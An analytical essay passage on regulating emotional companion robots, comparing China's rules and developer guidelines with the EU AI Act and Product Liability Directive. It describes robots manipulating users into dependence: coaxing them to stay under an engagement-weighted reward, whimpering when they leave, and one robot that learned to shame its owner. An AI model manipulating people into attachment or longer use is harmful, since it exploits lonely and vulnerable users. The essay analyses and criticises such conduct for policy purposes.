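Time spent with a robot is a poor measure of the problem. Suppose a housebound man and a woman who can still go out each talk to a robot for four hours a day. The man sees his daughter as often as before, but the woman has stopped going to her card club. A two-hour limit would treat them alike, although only the woman seems to be losing other company. To tell the cases apart, the controller would need to know how each of them lived before the robot came.

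In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage people's emotions. Geo News (2025) reports that the draft required providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and to intervene when someone showed signs of addiction. According to Sing Tao's *人工智能︱用户图自残须真人接管对话 网信办规范拟人化互动服务* (2025), the software would suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and a person would take over if a user talked explicitly about suicide. Providers would not be allowed to simulate an older user's relatives.

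The final rules took effect in July 2026. TRT Haber reports that they cover companion apps as well as large language models that imitate human interaction. Children under 14 need a parent's consent, and nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner. Inc. Russia (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, adds that the rules forbid emotional manipulation that makes people dependent. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent later removed intimate role-play from some of their chatbots, according to Eastern Eye. A program can enforce the age limits once it knows a user's age, but the ban on manipulation raises the same problems of judgement as the proposed standard.

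The Ministry of Science and Technology took a different approach in its guidelines for developers of intelligent robots, published on 30 November. The guidelines are recommendations, though firmly worded. Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation* reports that developers must not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment. They must also assess how hard it would be for users to leave, and provide a way to end the relationship. The rule on optimisation applies to the training of the controller, so the robot does not have to judge a user's dependence during a conversation.

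Suppose a robot learns from the reward

r = h + βt,

where h is the user's daily rating out of ten, t is the hours of use and β is the weight on time. One version of the robot coaxes people to stay, with a rating of 7 and four hours of use. Another lets them go, with a rating of 7.5 and two hours. If β is 0.5, the coaxing version scores 9 and the other 8.5, so training favours coaxing. If the developer obeys the guidelines and sets β to 0, the version that lets people go wins by 7.5 to 7.

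An inspector could check that β is 0, but this may not be enough. If people grow fond of the coaxing robot and start to rate it 8, it again earns the higher reward, even though the reward includes neither time nor attachment. A company can produce the same result without a learning algorithm by testing two versions and selling the one whose users renew their subscriptions more often. Developers should therefore have to disclose what they trained a new version to do and measure whether it makes people stay longer or see other people less.

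The guidelines give developers extra duties for robots that keep learning. They must define which decisions the robot makes and which people make, and specify when a person has to confirm an action. According to ITHome's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*, developers should also repeat the risk assessment after a major technical update. A change of language model like Kumma's would clearly warrant a new assessment.

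### The European Union's approach

The European Union has no equivalent rule about emotional modes. Its AI Act and its new Product Liability Directive deal with some of the same harms, and more of this law has taken effect.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it would mean for a companion robot |
|---|---|---|
| China's humanoid ethics standard | Plan open for comment until 9 December | An emotional off switch and limits on companionship |
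| China's guidelines for robot developers | Published on 30 November as guidance | No training for attachment or longer use |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | In effect since July 2026 | No virtual partners for minors and no manipulation into dependence |
| AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | In effect since 2 February 2025 | No manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm |
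| AI Act, duty to disclose AI | In effect since 2 August 2026 | People must know that they are dealing with AI |
| Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Compensation for harm from defects, including some that develop after sale |

The AI Act prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if the techniques cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It also bans systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the same condition about harm.

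These rules would probably prohibit a robot from persuading an isolated man to miss his hospital appointments, but might allow it to whimper whenever he left for supper, since nobody could identify a particular occasion when this did him significant harm. Xinhua's summary of the Chinese plan mentions no requirement of significant harm, so inducing dependence would itself breach the standard. The Chinese rule would therefore cover more of the behaviour that worries people, but manufacturers would find it harder to know whether they had complied.

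The European duty to disclose AI is narrower too. The provider must ensure that people know by their first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A resident with dementia may forget within hours, so continuous identification would serve her better, provided that she could understand it.

The Product Liability Directive applies after something has gone wrong. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. Software counts as a product. When judges decide whether a product was defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale.

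A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence fails if the defect comes from software that remains within the manufacturer's control. The developer of Arthur's third robot therefore could not avoid paying merely because the robot had learned in his room to shame him with blunt reminders in front of visitors. The preamble to the directive adds that manufacturers who design products capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. People can therefore be compensated even while philosophers disagree about whether there is a responsibility gap.

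But Arthur might still get no compensation. The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so he would need something like a diagnosed depression, not just an afternoon's humiliation. Manufacturers can also avoid liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available, though member states may remove this defence. A lonely user who became depressed would also struggle to prove that the robot was the cause, because loneliness can lead both to depression and to long evenings with a robot. Courts may presume the causal link in technically complex cases, but only if she first shows that it is likely.

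### The case for limits and the comfort they could remove

Users cannot inspect a robot's reward, and someone who has grown attached to a robot would find it hard to choose a less engaging one. Competition may make this worse, because a company whose robot lets users disengage may lose customers to a company whose robot doesn't, unless the law applies to both. Inc. Russia notes that emotional interaction could give makers of home robots an important advantage, and that the Chinese rules could restrict businesses that depend on holding users' attention and selling extra conversation features.

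The rapid growth in production is another reason to act early. China produced 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025 and more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, and officials expect over 100,000 for the full year. In June, UBTech presented companions with silicone skin that can recognise and reproduce more than 20 emotional expressions and states; premium versions cost around $137,000, according to Eastern Eye. In a passage quoted in UNN's *China wants to ban robots from making people fall in love* (2026), the industry ministry argues that distorted emotional bonds with robots threaten human dignity and people's physical and mental well-being.

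Other motives may have influenced the plan. UDN's *怕人類愛上機器人？*, citing CNN, reports that some researchers think policymakers worry about people relying on artificial partners while marriage and birth rates fall. That concern would justify different limits. Regulators trying to raise the birth rate would have no reason to consider an 80-year-old widow who was losing touch with her friends, although she would need special attention under a rule meant to protect users.

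The standard's scope is also hard to justify. It would apply only to humanoids, which excludes Paro, Lovot and a talking bear, although the July rules may cover the bear's conversation. Yet a humanoid shape made no significant difference in the Tufts group's experiment on protesting robots. A silicone face may affect people more strongly than a Nao's plastic one, but that would be a reason to regulate the effect rather than the shape.

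Protection against dependence can also conflict with privacy. To detect whether a resident has withdrawn from other people, a robot would have to record her habits for months, but the same plan would require it to delete her data within a set time. The developer could reduce the conflict by storing daily totals of robot use and visits instead of conversations, though a stranger could still infer from those totals how lonely she was.

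The most serious objection is that the rules could take comfort away from people who have few other sources of it. 24 Kanal's *Китай хоче оснастити роботів-компаньйонів кнопкою вимкнення емоцій* (2026) cites research published by Chinese state media in March 2026, which found that almost half of young people had turned to virtual companions when they felt lonely. The industry ministry accepts that robots can be good company, especially for older people, and wants basic companionship and safety functions to remain available at no extra charge, according to Taralej's *Китай предлага правила, които да предотвратят влюбването на хората в хуманоидни роботи*.

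It is hard to say how much comfort users would lose under the proposal. Antena 3's *China le interzice cetățenilor să se îndrăgostească de roboții umanoizi* (2026) reports the carmaker Chery's claim that MoBo, a companion robot the size of a small child, will end loneliness among older people. Trials of care robots do not support so strong a claim. But the average result of a trial does not show what a particular housebound woman would lose if her robot became curt after two hours because a regulator considered anything longer excessive.

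People can depend on a hearing aid or a neighbour's weekly visit without being harmed. Dependence on a robot becomes a problem when it displaces other company or when the maker uses it to get more time or money out of the user. A standard aimed at those two harms could let the woman talk to her robot all evening. It would forbid the robot to coax her into continuing when she wanted to stop, forbid the company to charge her for the robot's displays of affection, and require someone to check whether her friends still visited.
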